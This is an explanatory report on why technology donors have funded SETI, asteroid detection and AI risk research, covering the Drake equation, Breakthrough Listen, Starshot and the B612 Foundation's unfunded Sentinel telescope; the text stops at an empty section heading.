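# Why wealthy donors and technology founders have funded asteroid defence, SETI and AI risk research, and what motives are attributed to them

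## The three causes and the ways donors pay for them

Since the early 1990s, people who grew rich in technology have given money to three causes that most philanthropists don't fund: the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the detection of asteroids that could hit the Earth, and research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Franklin Antonio, who co-founded the chip company Qualcomm, left $200 million to the SETI Institute in California. 404 Media's *Qualcomm Cofounder Leaves $200 Million Gift to SETI Institute in His Will* linked the gift to a wider trend of technology founders paying for the search. Donors mostly say they give out of curiosity or fear for humanity's future, while other people often attribute the same gifts to a taste for science fiction, vanity or commercial interest.

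Two terms recur in these explanations. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not it threatens extinction. When Congress added both terms to the U.S. Code in December 2022, it limited existential risk to extinction. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counted outcomes that leave people alive, such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime. The statute's examples of threats include asteroid and comet impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and accidents with emerging technologies, but not contact with aliens.

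Asteroid defence begins with cataloguing. Astronomers repeatedly photograph the same parts of the sky, find the points of light that move against the stars, and compute where each body will be decades from now. They care most about near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. If they find a dangerous one early enough, a small push will be enough to make it miss Earth. In September 2022 NASA tested this by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The danger is real, but the odds of a major catastrophe are low. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey by a grantmaker that later became a major funder of AI risk research, made a rough estimate from the five mass extinctions in the fossil record. It put the chance of a natural catastrophe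 on that scale, from asteroids or any other natural cause, at about one in a million per century.

SETI is a search for signs of technology beyond Earth. Frank Drake made the pioneering radio search in 1960, pointing an 85-foot antenna at two Sun-like stars for 200 hours (Shostak 2009, *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*). The technology investor Yuri Milner launched Breakthrough Listen in 2015. Breakthrough Initiatives, the organisation behind it, says it covers a million nearby stars, the plane of the galaxy and 100 other galaxies, at radio and optical frequencies. Nobody has found anything yet. The work is cheap by the standards of space science, which helps to explain why private donors can sustain it. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Sagan 1982), a petition signed by Sagan and 68 others, put the cost of a systematic international search at a few million dollars a year for a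 decade or two.

Most of the money for AI risk research pays for salaries and computing time; the field has no instrument comparable to a telescope. Technical researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, work out what goes on inside neural networks, and test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Policy researchers work on regulation, liability and agreements between states. The size of the danger is much harder to establish than it is for asteroids, because there is no long record of past disasters from which to compute a rate. Estimates rely on argument and on tests of present systems.

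### Why a search belongs with two defences

SETI is grouped with asteroid defence and AI risk research because three lines of thought connect the search for other civilisations to the survival of our own, although SETI does not directly protect anyone.

The oldest goes through the Drake equation, which Drake wrote as an agenda for a small conference in 1961. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals astronomers could detect:

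$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ the number of habitable planets around each such star. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life appears, intelligence evolves and a detectable technology follows. L is the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) sets the product of the first three factors at 0.1 and, on optimistic assumptions, the product of the next three at another 0.1. N is then about 0.01 × L. Drake's first guess for L was 10,000 years, which would give 100 civilisations. If L is only 100 to 200 years, N is one or two.

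The last term of the Drake equation, L, is in effect the life expectancy of a technological society. Shostak noted that humans acquired radio and nuclear weapons at nearly the same time, and that if this is typical, species may become able to destroy themselves just as their radio signals become detectable. He acknowledged that this is speculation. Published estimates of L differ by a factor of 100,000.

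The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (1998) that the same silence is a warning. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system, through the first self-copying molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals, to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. Since nobody seems to have completed the list, at least one step, the filter, must be extremely improbable. Humans may have been lucky enough to pass it already, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations at humanity's stage fail, and humans should expect to fail too. Bostrom concluded that finding fossils on Mars would be terrible news, because a second origin of life so close to Earth would show that the early steps are easy and make it more likely that the filter lies ahead. He added that a filter has to stop practically every civilisation. Asteroids strike at random, so some civilisations would escape them, and a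 technology that every advanced society discovers and almost none survives fits much better. Garrett proposes AI as that technology, but he also thinks that machine civilisations would be especially good at space travel, so his argument requires the machines to perish along with their makers.

The best reply came from Bostrom's Oxford colleagues Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), who argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence is puzzling only to people who put single best guesses into the equation. In their simplified example, nine unknown factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to 0.1, the chance of a civilisation per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is almost impossible. If each factor can vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because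 a few very small factors can make the product tiny. When they recombined scientists' published estimates, the probability of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy was about 30%. They therefore call pessimism about human survival drawn from the quiet sky "unfounded". The reply is persuasive against the general warning but weaker against Bostrom's point about Mars, since independent life there would still make the early steps look easier.

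Some people also worry that contact itself could be dangerous. Early in 2015 a group that included the novelist David Brin and Elon Musk signed a statement opposing deliberate broadcasts to the stars until a worldwide discussion had taken place, as The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reported. Shostak answered that it was too late to hide, because a society centuries ahead of ours could already pick up ordinary radio and radar. Evidence cannot settle this, and *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) complained that many discussions follow the writer's own hopes and fears. The objection is to transmitting, and listening reveals nothing about us, so Stephen Hawking could warn against contact and still help Milner launch a search.

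These links have interested philosophers and astronomers more than they have influenced donors. Most SETI donors did not give to reduce a risk. When asked about his motives in Scientific American's *Alien Intelligence Search Gets Major New Push*, Milner said that people have wondered for generations whether they are alone. A donor worried about extinction could reasonably fund SETI, given Hanson's view that bad news about the filter would be worth having, but Milner gave a different reason.

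### Choosing a cause by comparison

Gifts for AI risk research often come with a more elaborate justification, which rests mostly on four ideas. The first is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and comparison to find where a donation does the most good. Its followers try to choose causes the way an investor chooses assets, giving little weight to personal attachment.

The comparison usually uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a natural catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this century and would kill all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths per century, or 80 a year, even though by far the most likely toll is zero. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so by this measure natural extinction looks like a minor problem.

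Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority of our time. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second also prevents every later generation from existing. If those future lives count, a tiny cut in the probability of extinction can outweigh very large benefits to people alive now. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they hold that failing to bring people into existence is no loss to anyone, and some economists object that giving the future so much weight would demand intolerable sacrifices today. Donors who think an AI disaster is likely within a few decades can justify their gifts by the benefit to people already alive, without being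 longtermists.

Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. When few others fund a problem, the next dollar may still go to the most obvious work. In 2014 Open Philanthropy found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general. The two largest, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each ran on about $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy suggested that the field was neglected because governments and companies have weak incentives to act on unlikely disasters whose harm everyone would share. But a field can also be neglected because nobody knows what would help, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not have a strong understanding of how more money would reduce risk. Its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, went on to pay for comparisons of specific dangers.

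### How the money moves

How much others can find out about a gift depends on its legal form. Most of these donors are American or give through American institutions, so the rules below are US rules.

| Vehicle | How it works | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor pays a charity. | Nothing from the donor. A public charity reports its total income from gifts but can keep donors' names out of the public copy of its tax return. |
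| Private foundation | The donor endows a charity that the family usually controls. It must distribute roughly 5% of its assets a year. | Each grant, with recipient and amount, along with assets and large contributors, in an annual return. |
| Donor-advised fund | The donor gives to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The law sets no deadline for them. | The sponsor's grants as a whole, but not which donor's account paid for which grant. |
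| Philanthropic LLC | The donor puts money into a company that can make grants, invest for profit and pay for lobbying. The deduction comes only when money reaches a charity. | No public list of grants, unless the owners choose to publish one. |
| Pledge of shares | The donor promises stock and transfers it later, perhaps in stages. | The announcement. At a listed company, directors, senior officers and the largest shareholders must also report gifts of stock after making them. |

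Donors combine these forms. A foundation can meet part of its annual minimum by paying into a donor-advised fund, after which public records no longer show where the money goes. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose an LLC in 2015 because it left them free to invest and take part in policy debates. The known gifts therefore come disproportionately from donors who use foundations or like publicity, and a donor with no recorded gifts to a cause may still be funding it.

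Headlines also blur the difference between pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is a promise to give, often without a recipient, a date or legal force. A commitment names a sum and a purpose, usually over a set period. Money counts as paid once it has left the donor's control. Milner's SETI funding shows how easily these are confused. Breakthrough Initiatives (2015) announced $100 million for two programmes, the search and a competition to design a message to other civilisations, while the organisation's website assigns the same $100 million to the search alone. Boucher (2015), in *Russian Billionaire Yuri Milner Funds SETI Initiative With $100 Million*, reported that the sum would arrive over ten years, so it was a commitment when announced. Space Coast Daily's *Breakthrough Listen* (2022), a promotional article, describes the programme as part of what Milner and his wife promised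 under the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires undertake to give away at least half their wealth, so adding the pledge to the commitment would count the same money twice. If a gift is made in shares, their value on the day of transfer may also be half the announced figure, or several times it.

### Three kinds of evidence about motive

A stated motive is a reason the donor gives for a gift, in an interview, a letter or a launch speech. Nobody is better placed than the donor to know the reason, and a statement made before any controversy deserves some weight. But donors speak to an audience, often with a press office's help, and they rarely volunteer that a gift saved tax, pleased a friend or helped a business. People also misjudge their own reasons.

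An imputed motive is a reason that someone other than the donor gives for a donation. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on the end of the world, writes that the people who pay for thinking about existential risk are "Really wealthy dudes who read a lot of bad science fiction". He adds that the very rich can absorb shocks in the near future and so are free to worry about the far future, and that their money carries unusual influence because few other interest groups care. Outsiders can see interests that donors would never mention, and Drezner's remark about wealth is at least plausible. However, he presents it as a conjecture and cites no donor's letters or decisions. His explanation would also apply equally well to a billionaire who funded AI research and one who funded asteroid telescopes, and it does not explain why most billionaires fund neither.

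The pattern of giving is harder to fake, because it costs money. Besides the SETI bequest, Antonio left about $200 million to a summer science programme for high-school students, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *He Lived Quietly and Then Gave $200 Million for a Science Immersion* (2023). Kane's *Alumnus and Qualcomm Co-Founder Franklin Antonio Gives $30 Million* records an earlier gift for engineering at his old university. He had also worked on the technical team for the SETI Institute's telescope, according to a colleague quoted in Labroots' *SETI Institute Receives $200m Philanthropic Gift from Franklin Antonio's Estate* (2023). All of this suggests that he loved science and engineering, and none of it suggests a fear of extinction. However, the inference covers only the gifts that became public. Patterns also mislead when an adviser chose the grants, or when two motives would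 have produced the same list, as concern about AI and a commercial stake in it sometimes do.

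## SETI: the donors who replaced NASA

NASA began a ten-year search for signals from other civilisations on Columbus Day 1992, and Congress cancelled it less than a year later. At Arecibo in Puerto Rico, astronomers used the world's most sensitive radio telescope to search nearby stars one by one, from a list of 1,000. At Goldstone in California, a second team surveyed the sky with a NASA tracking antenna. The two searches cost $12.3 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of NASA's budget. Four technology founders took over most of the cost of the star-by-star search, and American SETI has relied mainly on private money since.

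### Why Congress picked SETI

Politicians had been making fun of the search for 15 years by then. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's early plans one of his Golden Fleece awards for wasteful spending. According to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*, he accused the agency of exploiting the popularity of *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. He later removed the search's funding from the 1982 budget, and NASA restored it a year later after Carl Sagan persuaded him to drop his opposition. In 1992 congressional staff described a "giggle factor" to Scott Veggeberg for *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, saying that members could get their names into print by linking SETI with little green men. Representative John Duncan had done so that April, when he called the programme a "ridiculous luxury" and persuaded the House to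 remove its $13.5 million for the next year, but the programme survived.

Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada ended NASA's SETI programme with a last-minute amendment in September 1993. He hoped it would end "Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense", according to Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*. His office typed the press release on imitation SETI Institute letterhead, and it complained that after millions of dollars NASA had yet to bag one little green fellow (Sarah Scoles, *Feds Reluctant to Fund ET Search, Says 'Contact' Scientist in New Book*).

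Christopher Chyba offered a more dignified explanation in *Written Testimony of Christopher F. Chyba* (2001), telling a House subcommittee that Congress had acted out of concern about the budget deficit. Chyba worked for the SETI Institute and had reason to be polite to legislators, but the concern was real, and Congress was cutting other science projects in the same weeks. However, cutting $12.3 million made no visible difference to a deficit of about $250 billion, and the deficit doesn't explain why Congress chose this program. Seth Shostak said in the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Cosmos* that SETI was "an easy target" because ending it eliminated few jobs in any powerful politician's district.

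NASA and the National Science Foundation excluded SETI from funding until the late 2000s. Jill Tarter, the search's project scientist and the model for the heroine of the film *Contact*, told Nadia Drake in *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter* that SETI became a "four-letter S-word" at NASA headquarters. She said the National Science Foundation explicitly banned it in its call for research proposals.

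### Oliver and his old employers

Bernard "Barney" Oliver ran Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories for decades before he began a second career raising money for SETI. He had also helped direct the NASA design study that first drew Tarter into the field. After the vote, he wrote bitterly that Congress had saved the American taxpayer about eight cents a year. He then went to see his former bosses, William Hewlett and David Packard, who gave their own money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Intel co-founder Gordon Moore also contributed.

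Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth* reported that within three months the SETI Institute had raised $4.4 million of the $7.3 million it needed to stay on schedule until mid-1995. Each of the four donors had given on the order of $1 million, and they agreed to supply nearly all of the $3 million to $4 million the project would need each year after that. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke also gave money for a publicity campaign in Britain.

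The donors replaced between a quarter and a third of the money Congress had cut. That was enough for the star-by-star search, which the SETI Institute renamed Project Phoenix, because taxpayers had already bought the equipment. NASA had spent more than $50 million over 20 years, largely on receivers that could monitor millions of frequencies at once, and it now lent them to the institute long-term. Hewlett, Packard, Moore and Allen stepped in just as this expensive equipment became useful, so they got much more for their money than if they had started a search from nothing. The institute later used donated money to double the receivers' capacity.

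Phoenix looked for very narrow signals. Natural radio sources spread their energy over at least 300 hertz, according to Chyba, while a transmitter can confine its signal to less than one. The receivers split the radio band into 28 million channels and observed each star for five minutes at a time. When they detected a narrow signal, a second telescope far away checked for it. Because the Earth rotates, a signal from a distant star should arrive at the two sites at slightly different frequencies, and astronomers can calculate the difference exactly. Phoenix detected narrow signals all the time, and every one came from human technology.

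By 2001 the project cost $4 million to $5 million a year, all of it from donors, and had examined slightly more than half of its 1,000 stars. Progress was slow because Phoenix competed with other astronomers for time at Arecibo and got only 500 hours a year.

A smaller search at Harvard also lost NASA's support in 1993. Harvard SETI lists among its sponsors the Planetary Society, which Sagan co-founded and whose members pay subscriptions, and the Bosack/Kruger Charitable Foundation, which the founders of the networking company Cisco set up.

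### A telescope without a running budget

SETI researchers needed their own telescope to avoid queuing for time at Arecibo. Allen and Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, paid for the design of one that would serve SETI around the clock. A large dish is expensive because it is a huge, precise steel structure. The Allen Telescope Array would use computers to combine signals from about 350 mass-produced six-metre dishes, shifting much of the cost from steel to electronics, which get cheaper every year. Chyba put the total at about $30 million, a fifth of the price of a conventional telescope with the same collecting area. He told Congress that the array would be fully working in 2005.

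The Allen Telescope Array opened in 2007 with 42 dishes and has never grown to its planned size. Allen's gift paid to build the array but not to run it, and the University of California, Berkeley, covered most of the running costs. In 2011 the state faced a $26 billion deficit and cut the university's budget, and Berkeley withdrew. KUNC's *If E.T. Phones, Will We Hear?* reported that the array went into "hibernation" that April. This was just after NASA's Kepler telescope had produced a list of possible Earth-like planets, and Tarter was looking for $5 million to listen to them.

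A public appeal helped restart the array that December, and the research organisation SRI took over its operation. Tarter still had no money for the search itself. In 2012 she stopped directing SETI research at the SETI Institute to raise funds full time. She wanted a dependable $2 million a year and eventually an endowment. Her model was Oliver, to whom she gave most of the credit for keeping SETI going at the institute for two decades.

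Franklin Antonio of Qualcomm solved much of this problem by becoming the main benefactor of SETI at the array. According to the SETI Institute's *$200m Gift Propels Scientific Research in the Search for Life Beyond Earth* (2023), he had supported its work for more than 12 years, so he began no later than the year of the shutdown. He died in May 2022, and the institute announced the $200 million from his estate in November 2023. If it invested the whole sum and spent 4% a year, it would have $8 million annually, four times what Tarter had asked for. The radio search will not get all of that, because the institute also studies the origins of life and the habitability of other worlds.

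### Breakthrough Listen

In July 2015, Yuri Milner announced $100 million for SETI, the largest sum anyone had committed to the field. Spread over ten years, it came to $10 million a year, which was less than NASA's programme cost in 1993 and about half as much after adjusting for inflation. The sum looked enormous because funding for SETI had fallen so low.

Milner promised "a Silicon Valley approach to the search", The Space Review reported. He rented telescopes instead of building one. The operator of the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia said that about 20% of its annual observing time would go to Listen, and the Australian agency that runs Parkes agreed to sell Listen a quarter of that telescope's science time for five years. The rest of the money paid for computers to record and sift the data, and for the scientists who wrote the software. Phoenix had also used Parkes, as well as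 an older dish at Green Bank.

More recently, Listen has searched without buying telescope time. On MeerKAT, a large array in South Africa, Listen's computers copy the data that each antenna sends over the observatory's network. They divide the copy into channels about one hertz wide, aim electronic beams at stars within the telescope's view, and look for narrow signals while other astronomers make their own observations. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Охота на жизнь во Вселенной в фоновом режиме* (2026) that the system had checked more than 1.2 million targets since 2022. The idea goes back to Tarter's first SETI project, which borrowed radio data from a Berkeley telescope in the 1970s and analysed it with a cast-off computer. Milner's money made it possible on a scale earlier searchers could not afford.

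The number of targets slightly overstates the achievement, because a brief look at a star in someone else's field of view is worth less than a long, deliberate observation. The target list is still about a thousand times as long as Phoenix's.

Nobody outside Breakthrough seems to know how much of the $100 million Milner has paid, though years of rented telescope time and a staff of scientists show that the spending was substantial. Listen continued after its ten-year term ended in 2025. It has had its headquarters at the University of Oxford since 2023, under the astronomer Andrew Siemion, and the university said that the programme would keep its existing partners, including Berkeley and the SETI Institute.

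In 2026 Listen was working with the SETI Institute on the Allen array, which had 28 active dishes. Their campaign watches the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun. Observers in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face, and they might choose that moment to send a signal because human astronomers find many distant planets by watching for such crossings. The team held 126 observing sessions between August 2024 and August 2026. It has analysed 84 of them, in which its software flagged about 168 million narrow signals. After inspecting 11,212 plots by eye, the researchers kept 25 signals whose origin they cannot yet explain, according to Știrile ProTV's *Semnale radio misterioase detectate la SETI în căutarea vieții extraterestre*.

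Fourteen of the 25 came from one patch of sky in a single session, at closely grouped frequencies. Phoenix's experience suggests that human interference is the most likely cause, and the team plans to look at all ten positions again.

### Starshot

In April 2016 Milner announced a second $100 million, for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Each craft would be attached to a sail in space, a few metres wide and weighing about a gram, and lasers on the ground would push it. After about ten minutes under a 100-gigawatt beam, the craft would be moving at a fifth of the speed of light, fast enough to pass Alpha Centauri in about 20 years. Milner said from the start that a full mission would cost billions, on the scale of the CERN particle physics laboratory, and that his $100 million would pay only for the early research.

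Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* examined what happened to Starshot. Pete Worden, the former NASA official who directs the Breakthrough programmes, wrote that he had put the project on hold and was trying to pass parts of it to others. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose paper inspired Starshot, said of the promised money, "There was no $100 million." His group received less than $200,000 over eight years. He calculated that Breakthrough had spent roughly $4.5 million on about 30 contracts.

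James Benford, who led the sail team, called that figure absurd in *Starshot Is a Success* (2026). He estimated that the first phase cost $25 million, which is still only a quarter of the headline sum. The two men may be counting different things, since Lubin's total covers contracts and Benford's adds years of meetings, advisers and staff. Both figures are participants' estimates, and Breakthrough has not published accounts that would settle the matter.

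Benford also denies that the project failed. He says its first phase was meant to find out whether anything made beam-driven travel impossible, and that it found credible solutions, on paper, to the main problems. Breakthrough paused the project in 2024 to restructure and look for wider support. This is a fair defence of the research but a weaker one of the announcement, which came with a launch at the top of One World Trade Center and a film narrated by a Hollywood actor. The final report, dated September 2023, was still unpublished when Benford wrote.

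A simpler possible reason for stopping is the engineering. Kelvin Long, a physicist who took part early on, estimated that laser power currently costs $100 a watt, so a 100-gigawatt array would cost $10 trillion. The cost per watt would have to fall several thousandfold to bring the total down to between $1 billion and $5 billion. Long thought a launch might be 30 or 40 years away, while Milner, who was in his fifties when he announced the project, had hoped for 20.

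### What the donors said

Milner has explained his motives more fully than any other SETI donor. His parents gave him the same first name as Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space, and he took it as a message that he should go where nobody had been. He became a physicist. "Unfortunately, I did not do very well," he said in Scientific American's *Inside the Breakthrough Starshot Mission to Alpha Centauri*. So he went into business, made a fortune from early investments in Facebook and Twitter, and then began to think again about his "first love". He called the Breakthrough Initiatives his hobby. Lubin remembers him saying in private that he had dreamed since childhood of going to the stars.

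At Starshot's launch, Stephen Hawking raised the issue of human survival, saying that Earth was a wonderful place but might not last forever (Fortune, 2016). Milner himself gave wonder and unfinished business with physics as his reasons.

Albert Wenger, a venture investor who appealed for money to run the Allen array, gave a more defensive reason. In Continuations' *Funding SETI's Antenna Operations*, he argued that civilisations on Earth had fared badly when a more advanced one took them by surprise, and said he would rather humanity had some warning. He added that a discovery would advance science and bring nations together. The warning argument is unusual among SETI's supporters.

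Hewlett, Packard and Moore seem to have said little in public about their reasons, so their giving is better evidence of their motives. They gave when a modest sum would save a finished instrument, and they kept giving for years with no result. Oliver's request probably explains why Hewlett and Packard, his former bosses, chose this cause. It explains less about Moore and Allen, who had never employed him, and Allen later paid for a telescope of his own.

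### What others suspect

Observers often explain this funding by the donors' trades. SETI is a signal-processing problem that involves picking a faint, orderly pattern out of noise, using as many channels and as much computing power as the budget allows. Hewlett-Packard made electronic measuring instruments, Intel made chips, and Qualcomm built its business on separating many weak phone signals that share the same frequencies. A founder from one of these companies could judge a SETI proposal on its technical merits and see that each new generation of chips would improve the search. Antonio worked on the array's equipment himself. This explanation fits the engineers very well but Milner less well, since he trained in theoretical physics and made his money by investing. It is also compatible with curiosity as a motive, because people tend to be curious about things they understand.

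Others see SETI as a substitute for religion. The novelist Michael Crichton told an audience at Caltech in 2003 that SETI was a religion, because its claims rested on faith in numbers nobody could check. Some of the field's language supports this view. Sagan imagined a galactic encyclopedia with cures for cancer and instructions for living in peace, and Oliver, mourning the NASA programme, wrote that a single detection would enrich all our philosophy. Tarter replies that SETI is the opposite of faith. She told Drake that for thousands of years people could only ask priests and philosophers what to believe, and now they can do an experiment. When Drake asked whether a signal would ever come, Tarter said she was searching because she didn't know.

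Her answer deals with Crichton's charge against the science, but not quite with the donors' motives. They may well have paid for a scientific experiment out of a kind of religious longing. However, none of them is on record as saying so, and an observer could attribute the same motive to anyone who gives to cosmology.

Donors are also suspected of a more practical motive, prestige. A billionaire who pays for physics can appear alongside physicists, as Milner did with Hawking and Freeman Dyson at the Starshot launch. Milner thought he had failed as a physicist, so the company of great ones may have mattered a good deal to him. Lubin complained that Breakthrough supplied less than 5% of his programme's money while the public gave it all the credit. Prestige does not explain the earlier gifts well. In the 1990s SETI was so embarrassing that Tarter avoided telling fellow airline passengers what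 she did. Hewlett and Packard did not need the attention, and Antonio's largest gift came after his death.

In November 2017, newspapers using the leaked Paradise Papers reported that VTB, a bank controlled by the Russian state, had helped finance Milner's stake in Twitter, and that a financial arm of the state gas company Gazprom had funded a firm with an interest in his Facebook shares. Milner answered that these were ordinary commercial investments and that the state institutions had no say in his decisions. After these reports, a sceptic could see his science gifts as a way to become known for something other than Russian money. His nationality remained a sensitive subject. PetaPixel's *What Happened to the $100 Million Dream to Send Sub-Gram-Sized Cameras* (2024) first described him as Russian, then carried a correction noting that he had held Israeli citizenship since the 1990s and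 lived in the United States since 2014.

Milner announced both Listen and Starshot before the leak, which counts against the simplest version of this story. But people in Silicon Valley knew before 2017 that his funds had Russian investors, so he could already have wanted to be seen differently. His spending is mixed evidence. Starshot had a grand launch but little funding, which looks like a bid for publicity, though an enthusiast might also have acted this way on learning that he would not live to see the result. Curiosity is a better explanation than publicity for Listen, which has paid for ten years of routine observing that rarely made headlines.

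Avi Loeb, the Harvard astronomer who helped to lead Starshot, and Worden knew Milner's intentions best, but both declined to be interviewed by Scientific American and left the public defence to Benford. Benford defended the quality of the research but explained little about why Milner paid for it or why he stopped.

### Life with a few patrons

Without these donors, the United States would have had almost no radio search between 1993 and the late 2000s, when federal agencies would not pay for one. Private money also suited the work in some ways. Tarter said that National Science Foundation reviewers marked SETI proposals down because nobody could promise a breakthrough within a three-year grant, whereas Allen and Milner were willing to wait. The programme she wanted needed "an awkward amount of funding", too large for an ordinary research grant and too small to become a government project,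 but one rich person could easily pay for it.

Tarter did not want to depend on federal money alone again, because a single politician could cancel it. Starshot's scientists found that a single donor could do the same with less notice. Some of them heard only informally that the project was over. A team at the University of Sydney had studied how to keep the sail stable, without ever receiving money from Breakthrough. Members of the team said in 2025 that they had heard nothing for about two years. Benford warns that restarting will be expensive, because the people who did the work have dispersed and much of what they knew is not written down.

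Uncertain funding also discourages people from entering the field. Tarter worried that talented young researchers would stay away if choosing SETI meant risking everything. She wanted her successor as research director to be able to work without worrying about the next pay cheque.

Donors also influence the work they pay for. Mason Peck, an engineer and former NASA chief technologist, thought a voyage to another star system would be justified if it answered a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a planet's air contained a certain amount of oxygen. Milner wanted video or high-resolution pictures, which are far harder to send across four light-years. Allen, like many donors, preferred to build a telescope and leave others to find the money to run it, which was the immediate cause of the 2011 shutdown. The search for cheap ways to scan more sky has also produced tools that astronomers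 outside SETI use, and the Allen array was designed from the start to do radio astronomy and SETI at the same time.

Public money has returned only in small amounts. A later House bill proposed giving NASA $10 million over two years to look for signs of technology, and Tarter told Fox News that passing it would be a "sea-change" in Congress's attitude. In 2023 the SETI Institute still said its field was eligible for limited federal grants but otherwise depended entirely on private support. By then it had Antonio's bequest. In June 2026 it announced $1 million for ten projects from its own grant programme, on subjects including detecting life on Venus and how whales communicate.

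## Asteroid defence: the Sentinel telescope that donors did not fund

Between 2012 and 2017 the B612 Foundation, a small charity in Mill Valley, California, tried to fund a space telescope called Sentinel with private gifts. Sentinel would have mapped the near-Earth asteroids large enough to destroy a city. B612 needed about $450 million for it, but raised less than $12 million in those six years for all its work combined. Four technology founders had rescued NASA's SETI search within months, but no group of donors did the same for Sentinel, although it was meant to save lives.

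### From deflection to detection

The foundation grew out of a one-day meeting on asteroid threats at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2001. The astronauts Rusty Schweickart and Ed Lu and the scientists Clark Chapman and Piet Hut founded it and named it after the Little Prince's home asteroid in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's story. They first worked on ways to deflect an asteroid. One idea was the "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that would hover next to an asteroid for years while the spacecraft's slight gravity slowly pulled it off course.

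Lu said in Popular Science's *B612 Sentinel* that he and his colleagues had always assumed somebody else would do the first job, finding the asteroids. By 2011 they had concluded that nobody would. Astronomers had located about 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, but only about 1% of those at least as large as the one that flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest near Tunguska in 1908.

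The idea of asking donors came partly from a talk Lu gave at Google, where an audience member disputed his assumption that a private group couldn't raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities, cities and charities regularly raised $200 million for an art museum, an academic building or a stadium, so B612 reasoned that it could raise a similar sum to protect humanity. It announced Sentinel in June 2012 at the California Academy of Sciences, a San Francisco museum whose new building had cost $500 million. Lu said the whole mission would cost significantly less than that building, according to The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies*.

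Lu's comparison with museums and stadiums was weaker than it sounded, because cities pay for those partly with taxes and Sentinel would cost more than twice as much as the typical museum he cited. Asked why a charity should do a government's job, Schweickart said that federal budgets were severely constrained and that B612 could do it faster and more cheaply.

### A telescope near Venus

Telescopes on the ground work at night, when they point away from the Sun. They have great difficulty seeing an asteroid that approaches from the daytime side of the sky or spends most of its time inside the Earth's orbit. In December 2024 a ground-based survey discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 two days after it had made its closest pass by the Earth. Astronomers at first gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting in 2032, as Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, recount, though later observations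 removed the danger. (The third author is Philip Lubin, the physicist behind Starshot.)

Sentinel would have orbited the Sun at roughly the distance of Venus and looked outwards, scanning the region around the Earth's orbit with the Sun always behind it. An orbit at that distance takes about seven months, so the telescope would also have moved to the far side of the Sun from the Earth and detected asteroids that astronomers on Earth might wait years to observe.

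Sentinel would have used infrared light because many asteroids are nearly as dark as coal. They reflect little sunlight, but the sunlight they absorb warms them, so they glow in the infrared against cold space. This glow is also a better guide to size, since a small bright asteroid and a large dark one can look the same in visible light. On the ground, the warm atmosphere obscures much of this faint signal.

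The planned telescope was modest, with a half-metre mirror and a cooled 24-megapixel detector. It would have covered half the sky every 26 days and done much of the computing on board. B612 expected it to find half a million asteroids in five and a half years, including 90% of those wider than 140 metres. Congress had told NASA in 2005 to find that 90% by 2020. NASA concluded in a 2007 study that a telescope of this kind could almost meet the goal by itself if it launched by 2013.

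Ed Beshore, an astronomer who had run a leading ground survey, was more doubtful (Handwerk 2012, *Asteroid Hunter to Be First Private Deep-Space Mission?*). He agreed that only a space telescope could finish the job quickly, but said that ground telescopes could do it for far less money in 40 years or more, and that the delay was statistically unlikely to matter. He would not have spent scarce public science money on Sentinel, but he did not object to private donors funding it if they thought the matter urgent.

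### What NASA promised

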